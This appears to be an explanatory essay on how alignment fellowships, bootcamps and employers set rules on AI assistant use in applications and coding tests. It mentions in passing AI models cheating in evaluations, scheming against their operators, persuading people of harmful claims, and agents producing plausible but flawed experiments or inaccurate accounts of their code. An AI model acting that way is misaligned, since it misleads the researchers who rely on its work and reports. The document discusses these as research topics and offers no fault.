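# Rules on AI assistance in alignment training programmes and technical work tests

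## How alignment programmes select and train people, and what a rule on AI use settles

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Many newcomers enter the field through short courses, bootcamps and research fellowships, which train them and send some on to employers. Most of these organisations test applicants' technical skill at some point, so they need a rule on AI assistants. An AI assistant here means any language-model tool for coding, writing or analysis, from autocomplete to a coding agent, which writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input.

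In the summer of 2026, a recent mathematics and computer science graduate applied to MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a research fellowship. According to its page for that round, Autumn 2026, MATS bars applicants from writing any part of the application with a language model unless a particular test allows it, so the graduate had to write the essays without one. The next stage, as the graduate recounts in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, was a coding test with a built-in AI copilot. The graduate found the copilot "frustratingly stupid" and scored a poor 435 out of 600, but still got a place, with mentors from OpenAI's safety team.

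One applicant thus faced opposite rules from the same organisation within a few weeks. That can be reasonable, because the tasks differed. In the essays, the applicant had to explain how they thought about AI safety and what research they would propose, and a mentor who reads a model's answer learns about the model rather than the applicant. In the coding test, the applicant had to produce good evaluations of text that a language model had generated, which people now tend to do with an AI assistant. Presumably MATS wanted to see the applicant's own thinking in the essays and their handling of AI tools in the coding test, and a single rule would have undermined one of those aims.

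### The programmes

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp in London that lasts four or five weeks. It aims to teach the machine-learning engineering skills needed for technical safety work, mostly through pair programming on set exercises. For its ninth round, which ran from 5 October to 6 November 2026, applicants filled in a form, sat a coding assessment and had an online interview. The eighth round, in May and June, drew 571 applications and started with 27 people. ARENA chose them for their technical aptitude, especially in Python, and for how likely they were to go into safety work instead of general AI development.

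A research fellowship gives each person a mentor and a project. The MATS fellowship ran for ten weeks in Autumn 2026, and its next round will run for twelve, from 19 January to 10 April 2027, with a possible extension of six or twelve months, according to MATS's announcement. Applicants for that round submitted a general application and then went through central evaluations. Mentors then reviewed the applicants to their own streams, which are groups of fellows under one or more mentors. Mentors can add their own interviews and work tests, so two people in the same round may face different tests. MATS says it accepts about 4 to 7% of applicants.

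Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a four-month fellowship in which its staff mentor fellows towards a public output such as a paper. Anthropic said it would select the cohorts starting in May and July 2026 through an application with a reference check, then technical assessments and interviews, then a research discussion.

Short courses require much less time. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks, and consists of reading, writing and online discussion meant to give technical people a working picture of the field. BlueDot also offers a follow-up, the *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, in which participants spend 25 hours on one project and publish a write-up. Both require an application. For the sprint, BlueDot gives priority to graduates of the course and expects applicants to be comfortable coding already, since its mentors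 help shape projects and don't teach programming.

A job differs from all of these because the employer wants the work itself, for as long as the person stays. The usual stages are a résumé with application questions, a take-home assignment and live interviews. Anthropic's guidance for candidates, *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), covers these same stages.

People often go through several of these programmes in turn. MATS advises would-be fellows to practise coding challenges and to join bootcamps such as ARENA, and ARENA counts MATS fellows among its alumni. Over 35% of past Anthropic fellows later joined the company full-time. One organisation's rule can therefore give another a reason to change what it teaches. If a fellowship bans AI assistants in its coding test, a bootcamp whose trainees hope to join that fellowship has a reason to make them practise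 without one, whatever its staff think about using assistants in research.

### The stages of selection

The written application comes first. For Winter 2027, MATS asked for two answers of roughly 200 to 600 words each and a 20-minute reasoning test on numbers, probability and spatial problems. Later essays can count for much more. The Autumn 2026 applicant wrote about 4,500 words answering 14 questions from nine streams, and had the impression after the interview that one of those essays was the main reason they were interviewed.

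A standardised coding test is a timed programming test that a computer scores, often with some monitoring. The testing company CodeSignal sells a common one. According to CodeSignal's *What to expect when you take the General Coding Assessment (GCA)*, candidates have 70 minutes for four questions and must write their code inside the test, not in an outside editor. The company certifies a score only after checking the session for unusual activity.

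A work test is a scored task that resembles the job. A take-home is a work test that applicants do when and where they choose, usually with a time limit. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* describes a stream in MATS's summer 2026 round, run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI, that had a five-hour research-engineering take-home. The assessor typically sees the finished work and little of how the applicant produced it.

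In a live interview, interviewers can ask follow-up questions to check written work that nobody watched the applicant produce. The Autumn 2026 applicant had a 25-minute interview, which opened with a presentation on a paper the interviewers had sent the day before and then moved to the applicant's research interests. The applicant was "caught a bit flat-footed" when the interviewer brought up the earlier essay.

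Some mentors set a longer, more open research task. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability work (the study of what happens inside a model) at Google DeepMind, asked applicants in August 2025 to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a problem of their choice. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* came with advice on using language models for the task. According to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), he also planned a longer trial for Summer 2026, a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 people, only some of whom would continue.

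Other, shorter tests assess research taste, the judgment of which problems, experiments and explanations are worth pursuing. About 394 applicants in MATS's summer 2026 round took one, a structured exercise about a fictional research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* lists the grades, which run from "Exceeds" to "Below expectations", and a separate label, "Cheated", for people flagged for misusing AI tools.

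Tests change quickly from round to round. The Autumn 2026 coding test took the applicant about an hour and a half, while MATS told Winter 2027 applicants to expect three to five hours. A statement that a programme "allows AI" means almost nothing unless it specifies the round and stage.

### The possible rules

An organisation can ban assistants, permit them, require them, or vary the rule by stage. If assistants are permitted, applicants choose whether to use one, and the assessor grades the result. If they are required, the assessor expects to see the applicant use one and may grade how well they do so. Canva, the design-software company, now expects candidates for several engineering roles to bring tools such as Copilot, Cursor and Claude to technical interviews (Newton, *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews*). Anthropic varies its rule by stage. Its guidance, last updated on 10 July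 2025, lets candidates use Claude to polish an application they have drafted themselves, but not in take-homes or live interviews unless the company says so.

An employer can require an AI assistant through its choice of task, even if its instructions only permit one. Employers that use CodeSignal's tests can switch on an assistant named Cosmo, and CodeSignal logs the whole conversation for reviewers to read. In the lighter of its two modes, Cosmo helps with syntax errors and documentation. In the other, it is a full co-pilot, and CodeSignal's *Introducing AI-Assisted Coding Assessments* recommends this mode for tasks that nobody could finish in the time without AI. An applicant who declines help on such a task will fail it.

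A permissive rule also leaves open which tool applicants use and how much they may delegate to it. If the organisation supplies the tool, everyone works with the same one, but with a weak copilot the test partly measures patience, which seems to be roughly what happened to the MATS applicant. If applicants bring their own, the scores will reflect whose assistant was better. An organisation may also be happy for applicants to debug with an assistant but object to full delegation, where they hand the whole task to a coding agent and submit what it returns.

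### Measuring a person and teaching one

A rule on AI use can help an organisation measure what somebody can do, or it can help somebody learn. Separating these two purposes makes much of the disagreement over such rules easier to follow.

A bootcamp might ask trainees to write the attention step of a small language model. For each word in a sentence, the program scores how relevant every word is to it and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It must also stop each word from drawing on later words. A trainee can easily make the mistake of computing the weights first and then setting the later words' weights to zero. If all three words in a sentence have equal scores for the first word, each gets a weight of one third, and zeroing the two later ones leaves a total of one third instead of one. The trainee should instead exclude the later words before computing the weights. A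 coding agent will normally get this right on the first attempt.

If the rule permits any assistant, a bootcamp trainee can submit a correct program without noticing that the weights have to add up, even though the exercise was set to make them notice it. The University of New Hampshire's *AI Classroom Policy* makes the same point about its programming assignments: "The goal was never to have the program itself." The permissive rule does suit an employer whose engineers work with agents all day. That employer has little use for knowing whether a candidate can recall the order of two operations, and would rather know whether they can direct an agent through a larger program and catch its mistakes.

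If AI is banned instead, the trainee has to find the mistake themselves, and the employer gets a score for work that its staff rarely do without AI.

But it is hard to measure how well someone works with AI. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, about coding tests for research assistants, argues that coding knowledge still matters when AI writes the code, because a good assistant must recognise output that is needlessly complex or badly structured. Grading for that requires expert reviewers with time to read scripts closely, and even they may be unsure how to interpret what they read. Automatic scoring takes much less of reviewers' time, which matters to a programme with hundreds or thousands of applicants.

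The purpose alone doesn't determine the rule. An employer who believes that people catch an agent's errors only if they could have written the code themselves will want a ban even when the purpose is to measure people's skills. A bootcamp that aims to teach people to work with agents has to let trainees use them. Agentic coding workflows were among the topics that participants in ARENA's eighth round most often wanted added.

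Training and selection also differ in who is harmed when somebody breaks the rule. A trainee who secretly has an AI do an exercise mainly loses their own practice, and perhaps some of their programming partner's. An applicant who does the same on a take-home test may take a place from somebody who did the work. Advice may therefore be enough in training, but a ban in selection needs some means of enforcement, or applicants who ignore it will have an advantage.

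### How to tell whether a test forecasts anything

The predictive validity of a selection score is how well it forecasts later performance. Here are five invented applicants. A programme admits them all and tracks how they perform.

| Applicant | Test score | Place on the test | Place in mentor's later ranking | Published a paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Ben | 80 | 2 | 3 | no |
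| Chloe | 70 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| Dev | 60 | 4 | 5 | no |
| Eva | 50 | 5 | 4 | no |

Rank correlation compares the two orderings. It is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The usual formula, for n people without ties, takes the difference d between each person's two places:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The differences here are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, so their squares add up to 8, and the correlation is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6. With only five people, a correlation this high can arise by chance. Of the 120 ways to order them, 21 would give 0.6 or more, so a worthless test would do this well about one time in six.

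AUC (short for "area under the curve") suits a yes-or-no outcome. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two of the five, Ana and Chloe, published a paper and three did not, which makes six pairs to compare. Ana outscored all three who did not publish, and Chloe outscored Dev and Eva but not Ben. The person who published scored higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83.

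Another difficulty is that real programmes rarely see how the people they turned away would have done. Suppose this one had admitted only the top three on the test. Their test order is Ana, Ben, Chloe and the mentor's order is Chloe, Ana, Ben, which gives a correlation of −0.5. Although the test did a fair job across all five, it now appears to rank weaker people higher.

The choice of outcome matters at least as much. MATS has compared its selection scores with both admission and mentors' evaluations of fellows during the programme. A high AUC for admission is partly circular if the score helped decide who was admitted. Mentors' evaluations are closer to what selectors want to predict, but they exist only for people who were admitted.

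### What coding agents can do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March 2026, Cotra (2026) put the horizon of the newly released Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on software tasks, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The coding tests and take-homes described above take three to five hours, so they were already shorter than tasks an agent could often finish alone, and models have improved since. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue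 on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At least some alignment researchers divide their work with AI along similar lines. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) notes that AI wrote practically all the code, that the ideas for the analysis were joint, and that the author alone wrote the text of the post.

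## The case for working without assistants

A coding agent can often finish a take-home alone, so a good submission no longer shows that the applicant could have produced it. The simplest remedy is to make applicants work without any AI assistant. Someone can favour this and still think researchers should use AI all day once they have the job. Anthropic took this position in an application form that Willison (2025) copied onto his blog in February 2025. The company encouraged people to use AI systems "during their role" but asked them not to while applying, because it wanted to evaluate their "non-AI-assisted communication skills". Anthropic has since adopted a rule that varies by hiring stage.

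### Which organisations publish a ban

MATS kept its broad ban for the Winter 2027 round, which took applications until 6 September 2026. Under MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants may not use a language model to write any part of the application unless a work test or form explicitly permits it. MATS monitors for this and may disqualify applicants it catches.

Applicants can learn little about the coding test from this wording. MATS used the same wording for its Winter 2026 round. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), by an applicant from around that time, describes a CodeSignal test in which MATS did not allow AI. By Autumn 2026 that stage had its built-in copilot, so MATS had kept its default rule but changed the exceptions.

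CodeSignal bans AI in its own General Coding Assessment. Its *General Coding Assessment Rules and Setup* lets candidates search the web for syntax, such as which operations a C++ queue offers, but they can't open a page that explains how to build a double-ended queue. They may not use AI even for syntax. CodeSignal wants to spare people from memorising commands while still making them work out the solution, and presumably it bans AI because a chatbot might give them the solution too. The rule doesn't cover tests in which an employer has switched on the AI assistant Cosmo.

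The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a partial rule on AI assistance. Its *Expression of Interest*, a job advert for the cyber and autonomous systems team, lets people use AI to support an application, but UK AISI may withdraw an application for plagiarism if the applicant presents AI-generated ideas as their own. The advert refers applicants to further guidance, presumably the Civil Service's *A candidate's guide to artificial intelligence (AI) in recruitment*, which bars AI from live assessments at every stage and from numerical and situational-judgement tests. It is still unclear whether applicants may use AI in take-home coding tests, which UK AISI's *Careers* page lists among the assessments for technical roles without giving a rule on AI.

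Other alignment organisations publish no rule on AI use where they describe their selection process. ARENA's call for applicants to its ninth round mentions a coding assessment without giving details. METR's *Careers* page lists a code screen, take-home work tests and an in-person trial of about two days. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against the people who run them, sets a take-home of two to two and a half hours. Its *Careers at Apollo* page asks for people who make "fluent, daily use of AI tools and coding agents", so a ban on AI in the take-home would be surprising, though the page doesn't rule one out. The careers page of Redwood Research, which also does technical safety research, describes no tests, but yeedrag received essay prompts from Redwood and UK AISI while applying to Astra, another fellowship. Any of these organisations may send applicants a rule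 along with the test.

### A score should describe the applicant

An employer will provide the same AI models whichever applicant it hires, so it needs a test score that distinguishes the applicants. If a model does most of the work in the test, the score mainly reflects the model, which the employer already has.

When applicants work without AI, the selector can see how their abilities differ. Suppose three applicants would score 350, 450 and 550 out of 600 on their own, and a coding agent scores 580. If all three hand the test to the agent, they all score about 580, and whoever comes first probably owes it to luck or a slightly better tool. The Civil Service's *Guidance on the use of Generative AI (Gen AI)* gives much the same reason for keeping AI out of its tests, which is that responses should "reflect your own abilities and potential".

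A ban on AI assistance can be narrow. The software company Sonar treats the use of AI coding tools as a skill and expects engineering candidates to describe how they use them. But Sonar's *Our Philosophy* also warns of a coding interview with a very simple problem and no AI, to check whether people can do basic coding on their own. This check takes a competent applicant almost no effort and would screen out someone who can't program at all.

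If a test is meant to do more than enforce a minimum standard, the case for banning assistants assumes that people who do better unaided will also do better research once they have the model. If the applicant who scored 450 directs agents better than the one who scored 550, the test has accurately measured the wrong skill. The assumption seems safer for written answers than for code. A mentor who asks why a research question matters wants the applicant's own judgment and will still want it on the project, whereas researchers now delegate much of their programming.

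A ban on assistants also can't fix a test that is too easy to distinguish between most applicants. One applicant, yeedrag, scored a full 600 on the MATS test and estimated the average score at about 540. yeedrag also reported that most people with full marks don't get in, some with 480 or 500 do, and many mentors give the score little weight. These figures come from one person, and nobody knows how many of the high scores were honest. But if most applicants really do score near the top, selectors can use the test to rule out weak programmers but learn little from it about the rest, even if everybody obeys the rule.

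### Noticing that an agent's experiment is wrong

When a coding agent writes an experiment, it can make a mistake that causes no error message and gives a believable result. Someone then has to notice that the result is wrong, and a person who couldn't have written the code may not know what to look for. Employers should therefore hire people who could have written it, and the only way to identify them is to watch them work without an agent.

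This matters more in alignment than in most software work, since the researcher may be investigating the same kind of system that wrote the code. UK AISI's advert lists studying "models cheating in evaluations" as part of the team's day-to-day work, and someone doing that work can't rely on a model alone to check that an evaluation is sound.

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know whether a probe can detect when a language model is lying. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, here "lie" or "truth", from the numbers inside the model as it processes a text. The researcher has 200 scenarios, and the model lies in half of them. Each scenario is worded in five different ways, which makes 1,000 examples. A coding agent writes a script that shuffles the examples, trains the probe on 800 and tests it on the other 200. The probe gets 91% right, compared with 50% for guessing,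 which is good enough to report but not good enough to look suspicious.

The result may be worthless, because test data has leaked into the training data. All five versions of a scenario have the same label, and the shuffle scatters them across both sets. The chance that a test example's other four versions all landed in the test set too is roughly 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Nearly every test example therefore has a reworded copy in the training set, and the probe can succeed by recognising the scenario and recalling its label. A probe that has learned nothing about lying, but recognises 82% of the test examples and guesses at the others, will score 82% plus half of the remaining 18%, which is 91%.

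The script should have shuffled the scenarios, keeping all five versions of each one together, and used, say, 160 for training and 40 for testing. The same probe would then score about 50%.

A good programmer might not notice the problem, because the script contains no bug in the usual sense. A random split is standard practice and would be correct if the examples were unrelated. Someone who has written such scripts by hand has had to decide what to shuffle and may remember to consider it here, while someone who has only ever received finished scripts may never have thought about it. So far, the example supports the argument for working without assistants.

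But the researcher can find this leak without writing Python from memory, as long as they know where the examples came from and why near-copies are a problem. They could ask the agent how it split the data, or tell it to give every scenario a random label, the same for all five versions, and then train and test the probe again. A sound evaluation would then give about 50%, because the labels would be meaningless, while the leaky one would still give about 91%. An excellent programmer who reads the script only for bugs will miss the leak.

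The example is therefore a reason to test what people know about experiments, which the usual coding tests barely do. The MATS test that yeedrag took was mostly about restructuring existing code. LASR Labs, a London research programme, used a different CodeSignal test with ten multiple-choice questions on machine learning, one algorithm problem and two machine-learning programming tasks. After getting full marks on the MATS test, yeedrag had to guess at many of the multiple-choice questions on the LASR test, but still scored 544 out of 600. This is only one person's experience, but coding skill and knowledge of machine learning evidently don't always go together.

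An employer could test this skill more directly by giving applicants the leaky script and asking what is wrong with it. A ban on assistants would make sense in that test, since a model told to look for leaks would probably find this one. But this also weakens the argument, because an employer has less need of a person who can catch an agent's mistake if a second agent can catch it. The argument works only if people who can write experiments unaided catch errors that would otherwise get past both the agents and colleagues who can't write experiments unaided. That is plausible for mistakes that depend on how the data was collected, which an agent may not know, but an invented example can't show how common such mistakes are.

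### Equal conditions

If applicants may use any tool, those who can afford the best coding agent have an advantage over those with a free chatbot. This is a problem for programmes that want applicants from many countries and backgrounds. A ban removes this advantage if everyone follows it. The Civil Service defends its ban on AI in live assessments as a way to treat candidates fairly and judge them on merit.

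This argument assumes that better tools raise scores enough to matter and that applicants obey the ban. The first assumption is easy to believe for long coding tasks. The second is the problem, because a ban that applicants can break without consequences favours those who break it.

Suppose 100 people take a test and the best 20 go on to the next stage. Ten of the 100, who are no better or worse than the others, secretly use an agent and get the ten highest scores. On merit, about two of them would have gone through. Instead all ten do, and about eight honest applicants lose their places. The programme has also selected for a willingness to cheat, a bad trait in someone who will report experimental results.

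CodeSignal's *Prevent and detect cheating in recruiting* reports that average scores rose by 7.76% at organisations that didn't monitor their tests and by 1.78% at those that did. The gap is in the direction one would expect if monitoring reduces cheating, but it is a poor estimate of how much people cheat, because CodeSignal sells the monitoring and organisations that pay for it may attract different candidates. MATS also ran an AI-text detector, which estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. According to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, the detector flagged at least one answer from 37% of the applicants it checked, though some of them may only have had their English corrected.

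Supporters of a ban can answer that organisations should watch people work. This needn't take long. When Google DeepMind interviewed yeedrag for the Astra fellowship, the interviewer opened a shared notebook and gave yeedrag about seven minutes to solve a coding problem. yeedrag didn't finish but explained the solution aloud, and later received an offer. METR's staff have far more time to see how somebody works during its two-day trial.

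Live checks take up staff time, however, so they come late in the selection process. MATS's CodeSignal test was unmonitored when yeedrag took it, and mentors sent invitations to interviews and work tests afterwards. In the example above, a strict interview might expose all ten cheats, but the eight honest people they displaced would already have been rejected, and would stay rejected unless the programme reconsidered them.

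An organisation can also equalise conditions by giving everyone the same assistant. Some applicants will secretly use a better one, but they gain less over someone with a decent assistant than over someone with none. On fairness alone, a ban is a good rule for a supervised test but probably the worst available rule for an unsupervised one. An organisation that still wants to ban AI from take-homes needs reasons other than fairness, and has to accept that some honest applicants will be at a disadvantage to those who cheat.

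### Practice before supervision

In the jobs they hope to get, trainees will spend much of their time supervising coding agents. The case for training without assistants is that this work requires fundamentals, meaning the programming, mathematics and machine learning that a person can use without help, and that people learn fundamentals largely by making mistakes and tracking them down. A trainee who writes the lie-detection script alone may well shuffle all 1,000 examples, score 91%, and then learn from a teacher why the score is meaningless, a lesson they are likely to remember. If an agent split the data correctly for them, they would miss that lesson, much like the trainee who never notices that attention weights have to sum to one.

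Trainees who work without AI can still get plenty of help. At ARENA they mostly work in pairs, with teaching assistants in the room. ARENA reports that one participant in its seventh round hadn't expected to learn so much from the others, including during pair programming. A partner wants to know why you are doing something, and a teaching assistant can give a hint without giving the whole answer. A chatbot can do both if the trainee asks it to, but a tired trainee can just as easily ask it for the answer.

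ARENA doesn't seem to go as far as banning assistants. The optional first week of its ninth round included the use of "GPT-3 and 4 to streamline your learning". That line must date from a much earlier round, given the age of those models.

Motivation is a related concern at LakeCTF, a computer-security contest at the Swiss university EPFL in which contestants solve hacking puzzles to find a hidden piece of text. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* forbids all language models, including autocomplete, partly because beginners have little reason to learn when their peers' chatbots solve a puzzle at the first attempt. It also criticises the fact that contestants now do best by tuning their agents instead of studying the subject. A bootcamp has no scoreboard, so the pressure is presumably weaker, but a pair who have struggled with an exercise all morning may feel something similar when the pair beside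 them finish it with an agent in ten minutes.

The case for working without assistants assumes that an hour of unaided practice teaches more of the fundamentals than an hour with an assistant, and that those fundamentals later help people catch an agent's mistakes. Experiments on learning bear on the first assumption, but ARENA's own surveys can't settle either. In the seventh round, participants' average confidence rose from 4.9 to 7.4 out of 10 in PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks, and from 5.5 to 9.0 in building one kind of reinforcement-learning agent. But participants rated themselves, and someone who can build such an agent only with an assistant's help might also give themselves a 9. ARENA would learn more from a short unaided exercise at the start and end of the course.

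Unaided practice is also slow. ARENA's main programme lasts four weeks, and participants in the seventh round estimated that they would have needed over nine weeks to learn the same material unsupervised. With so little time, a trainee who loses an afternoon to a broken software installation may not reach the exercise on evaluation design. The case for banning assistants is good for tasks where trainees learn from their mistakes, as with the leaky split, but weak for installing software or formatting a chart.

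## The case for allowing any tool the job allows

Alignment researchers now use AI assistants for much of their coding, so a test without them puts applicants in conditions they may seldom work in again. Some people conclude that a programme should let applicants use whatever tools they would use on the job and judge the result. Neel Nanda selects people for his MATS stream this way, and BlueDot Impact gives similar advice to people it is training.

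### Nanda's research task

Nanda has long preferred a sample of research to an interview. He commented on *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of the usual process, that his own stream relied heavily on a work task and held no interviews. In the round that closed on 29 August 2025, applicants spent 12 to 20 hours on an interpretability problem and sent him a write-up. They had two more hours for an executive summary, and general study beforehand didn't count towards the time. He hoped to learn something new from each write-up, ideally a hypothesis about a model with the evidence for and against it.

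He strongly recommended that applicants use language models for code, prose and anything else. "I want to gauge how well you'll do as a researcher," he explained, and a researcher would have those tools. He also gave applicants a file of papers, tutorials and library code to load into a model, totalling about 600,000 tokens (word fragments).

In return, applicants had to answer for the quality of their code and writing, and Nanda warned that he would reject documents that "read like LLM slop". Under this rule he only has to judge whether a paragraph is good, whereas MATS's general ban on model-written applications requires someone to work out whether a model wrote it. Applicants to his stream can still cheat by working for 40 hours and reporting 20.

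The task was also only a first filter. About 32 people went on to five paid weeks online, which ended with a full-time, two-week research sprint in pairs. Nanda then chose about eight of them for a 12-week research phase, based largely on the sprint. Anyone who had passed the task on an agent's work alone would have had to keep relying on the agent for two weeks while working with a partner.

The next round had a deadline of 23 December 2025. Its announcement on DMANET gives the same two phases, with the same lengths and numbers of places, and doesn't mention AI tools. Nanda's general advice in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* is that it's a mistake not to make language models a core part of one's coding. That advice was still online in July 2026, when his stream wasn't taking applications.

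The research Neel Nanda wants has shifted somewhat. In August 2025 he already doubted that anyone could completely reverse-engineer a model. The current MATS page for his stream, *Neel Nanda*, puts simple methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning and editing it to see what changes, alongside work on the model's internals.

The tools changed much more. In August 2025 Nanda recommended Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison (2026) dates a turning point for coding agents to that November, when Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were the new models. A rule with the same wording would therefore have let applicants hand far more of an experiment to AI in December than in August.

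### BlueDot's sprint

BlueDot Impact goes further than Nanda and tells participants in its research sprint to use language models or coding agents for all of their code. The advice comes from Sam Dower's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*, written in March 2026 for a 30-hour sprint (BlueDot now lists it at 25 hours). To vibe-code is to have an AI write a program from plain instructions, often without reading the code closely. Dower at first felt guilty about doing this, as if it were cheating.

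The first reason is that AI tools can save time. Dower thinks 30 hours is too short to learn both engineering and research, and that a sprint should build research taste, which comes from running many experiments and being surprised by some of them. Suppose an experiment takes an hour to plan and interpret, and four hours to code by hand. A participant can then finish six experiments in 30 hours. If an agent cuts the coding to half an hour, they can finish 20, but if they also spend an hour and a half checking the agent's code, they can finish only ten. Much of the benefit therefore depends on how quickly participants can check the code.

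Dower's second reason is that participants can spend the hours they save on deeper research and on writing. A published write-up brings feedback and new opportunities, and Dower says nobody will be impressed by how "human written" the code is. Dower is probably right about readers, as long as the code does what the write-up claims.

Dower's third reason is that coding with AI is a skill worth practising, because models will be faster at coding than people from now on. This reason is weaker, because Dower also suggests that people learn to use AI by asking an AI for tips. If they can learn the skill that way, they have little need of a research sprint to practise it.

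Nanda disagrees with Dower about what a beginner should practise. He tells newcomers to set research taste aside at first, because it can take months to find out whether an idea was good. He would rather they worked on skills with quick feedback, such as writing, running and debugging experiments. A sprint is very short compared with those months. A participant can find out within an hour whether an experiment worked, but may finish the project without learning whether the question was worth asking. The sprint may still teach them the useful skill of interpreting results, and an agent frees up time for that.

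Neither Nanda nor Dower thinks people should always delegate. Nanda wants people working through ARENA's exercises to write the code themselves and use a chatbot only as a tutor. Dower grants that there is "a time and a place" for writing every line yourself.

### What a person and a model do together

Nanda and Dower both care about what a person and their tools produce together. In September 2025, Nanda wrote that his fellows of six months earlier had been strikingly better than those of a year earlier, and he attributed a good part of the improvement to better language models. A test without those models would not have measured that part.

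The argument for allowing assistants in tests works only if they help some applicants more than others. If they helped everyone equally, a ban would lower every score by the same amount and leave the applicants in the same order, so programmes would have no need to allow them.

Suppose Farah can finish three sound experiments in 12 hours on her own and five with an agent, while Goran can finish two on his own and eight with an agent. An unaided test favours Farah, so the programme gets five experiments instead of eight. Even if the programme already owns the model, it gets more out of it by choosing Goran. If the agent had added three experiments for each of them, the unaided test would have ranked them correctly. Neither Nanda nor Dower offers evidence on how often using an agent reverses the ranking of real applicants.

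Taken literally, the argument also justifies too much. Researchers often ask colleagues for help, but a programme would learn little from a take-home test that an applicant did with a friend from Google DeepMind. Once hired, the applicant would still have access to an AI model but not to that friend's help. So the argument supports allowing the tools people will have on the job, which aren't always the ones they can use while applying.

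### Why an open-ended task suits the rule

An AI agent may reach the top score on a fixed coding problem no matter who is using it, but a research task has no top score. Better tools let everyone do more in 12 hours, so the assessor can expect more. The assessor also sees how applicants decide what to study, when to give up and how much to claim, which they don't have to decide in a fixed problem.

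One such decision shaped a project from BlueDot's January 2026 sprint, which BlueDot Impact (2026) published as an outstanding submission. Mutalib Begmuratov planned to replicate a study of poems used to attack language models, but the paper left out too much detail. After talking to a mentor, Begmuratov switched to reproducing a study of whether models will try to persuade people of harmful claims. An agent could probably have written most of the code for the persuasion study, but a test that assigned everyone that study from the start would have shown nothing about the decision to switch.

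Nanda's wish to learn something new also makes full delegation harder. If many applicants ask similar models for a promising project, they will presumably get similar suggestions, and few of those will surprise him. Applicants can already converge on the same topics without delegating. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, the applicant regrets writing an essay for Anthropic on a very popular topic and advises others to choose one that few people will write about.

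The drawback is that an expert has to read every submission. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, an analysis of MATS's summer 2026 round, reports that 791 applicants reached the third stage of the empirical track and that MATS rejected 892 at the second. Reading a research write-up from each of them would take about 280 hours, at ten minutes per write-up. MATS instead begins that track's second stage with one or two standardised assessments, and only the applicants who advance then apply to particular streams.

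The work is also a burden on applicants, who may spend up to 22 hours on it for one stream. That is less unusual than it sounds, since the Autumn 2026 applicant spent 35 to 40 hours on MATS altogether, more than half of it on essays. Nanda has tried to make the task worthwhile for people he rejects, and says some of them enjoyed it enough to pursue research anyway.

A little evidence suggests that his process finds people whom other mentors want. The MATS analysis includes 23 Nanda trainees who were also in the general pipeline. Mentors ranked 13 of them (57%), compared with 19% of all third-stage applicants. These mentors were probably from other streams, since Nanda selects separately. With only 23 people, the uncertainty range is 37% to 74%, which is still well above 19%. But Nanda's trainees had probably gained research experience with him as well as passing his test, and the comparison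 can't separate the two effects. Conmy, another mentor, also interviews people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda doesn't take, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*. However, Conmy is a former fellow of Nanda's and was working for him in 2025, so his confidence in the sprint isn't very independent.

Realistic tasks have also become harder to keep using as models improve, and the designer of Anthropic's performance-engineering take-home test gave up realism with regret, according to *AI resistant technical evaluations*.

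### Asking the model to check its own code

Dower expects participants to worry about whether the code runs the experiment they intended, and suggests they ask the same model to summarise the code, then keep questioning the model until they feel confident.

Reading the agent's summary will catch some mistakes. If a participant asked for a probe on one layer of a model and the agent used another, an accurate summary will include the layer the agent used, and the participant will spot the mistake faster there than in 300 lines of Python.

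The leaky lie-detection script is a harder case. An accurate summary would be that the script shuffles the examples, trains on 800 and tests on 200. Someone who knows why near-copies are a problem would suspect a leak from that summary, but someone who doesn't would find it reassuring.

Feeling confident is also a poor reason to stop asking questions. Nanda warns in his guide that feeling "really convinced that it's true" is very different from its being true. A fluent explanation can convince people whether or not the code works, and participants who want to get on with the next experiment have an incentive to be convinced early.

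The model's account may be wrong too. *The serious people are in War Mode* is a write-up by a fellow who attended MATS from January to March 2026. In a reply published with it, the fellow recalls recognising only quite late in the programme that the AI's work had a consistent problem rather than occasional flukes. The fellow now hopes to have Claude ask Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for a review, or the other way round. If a full-time fellow needed most of a programme to see the pattern, a participant with 30 hours could easily miss it.

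A second model is a better check because it may not make the same mistakes as the first, although models trained on similar data will share some. Nanda suggests telling the reviewing model that somebody else did the work, since models tend to criticise work less when the user seems to have written it. But a second model that reads only the code can't detect problems in the data.

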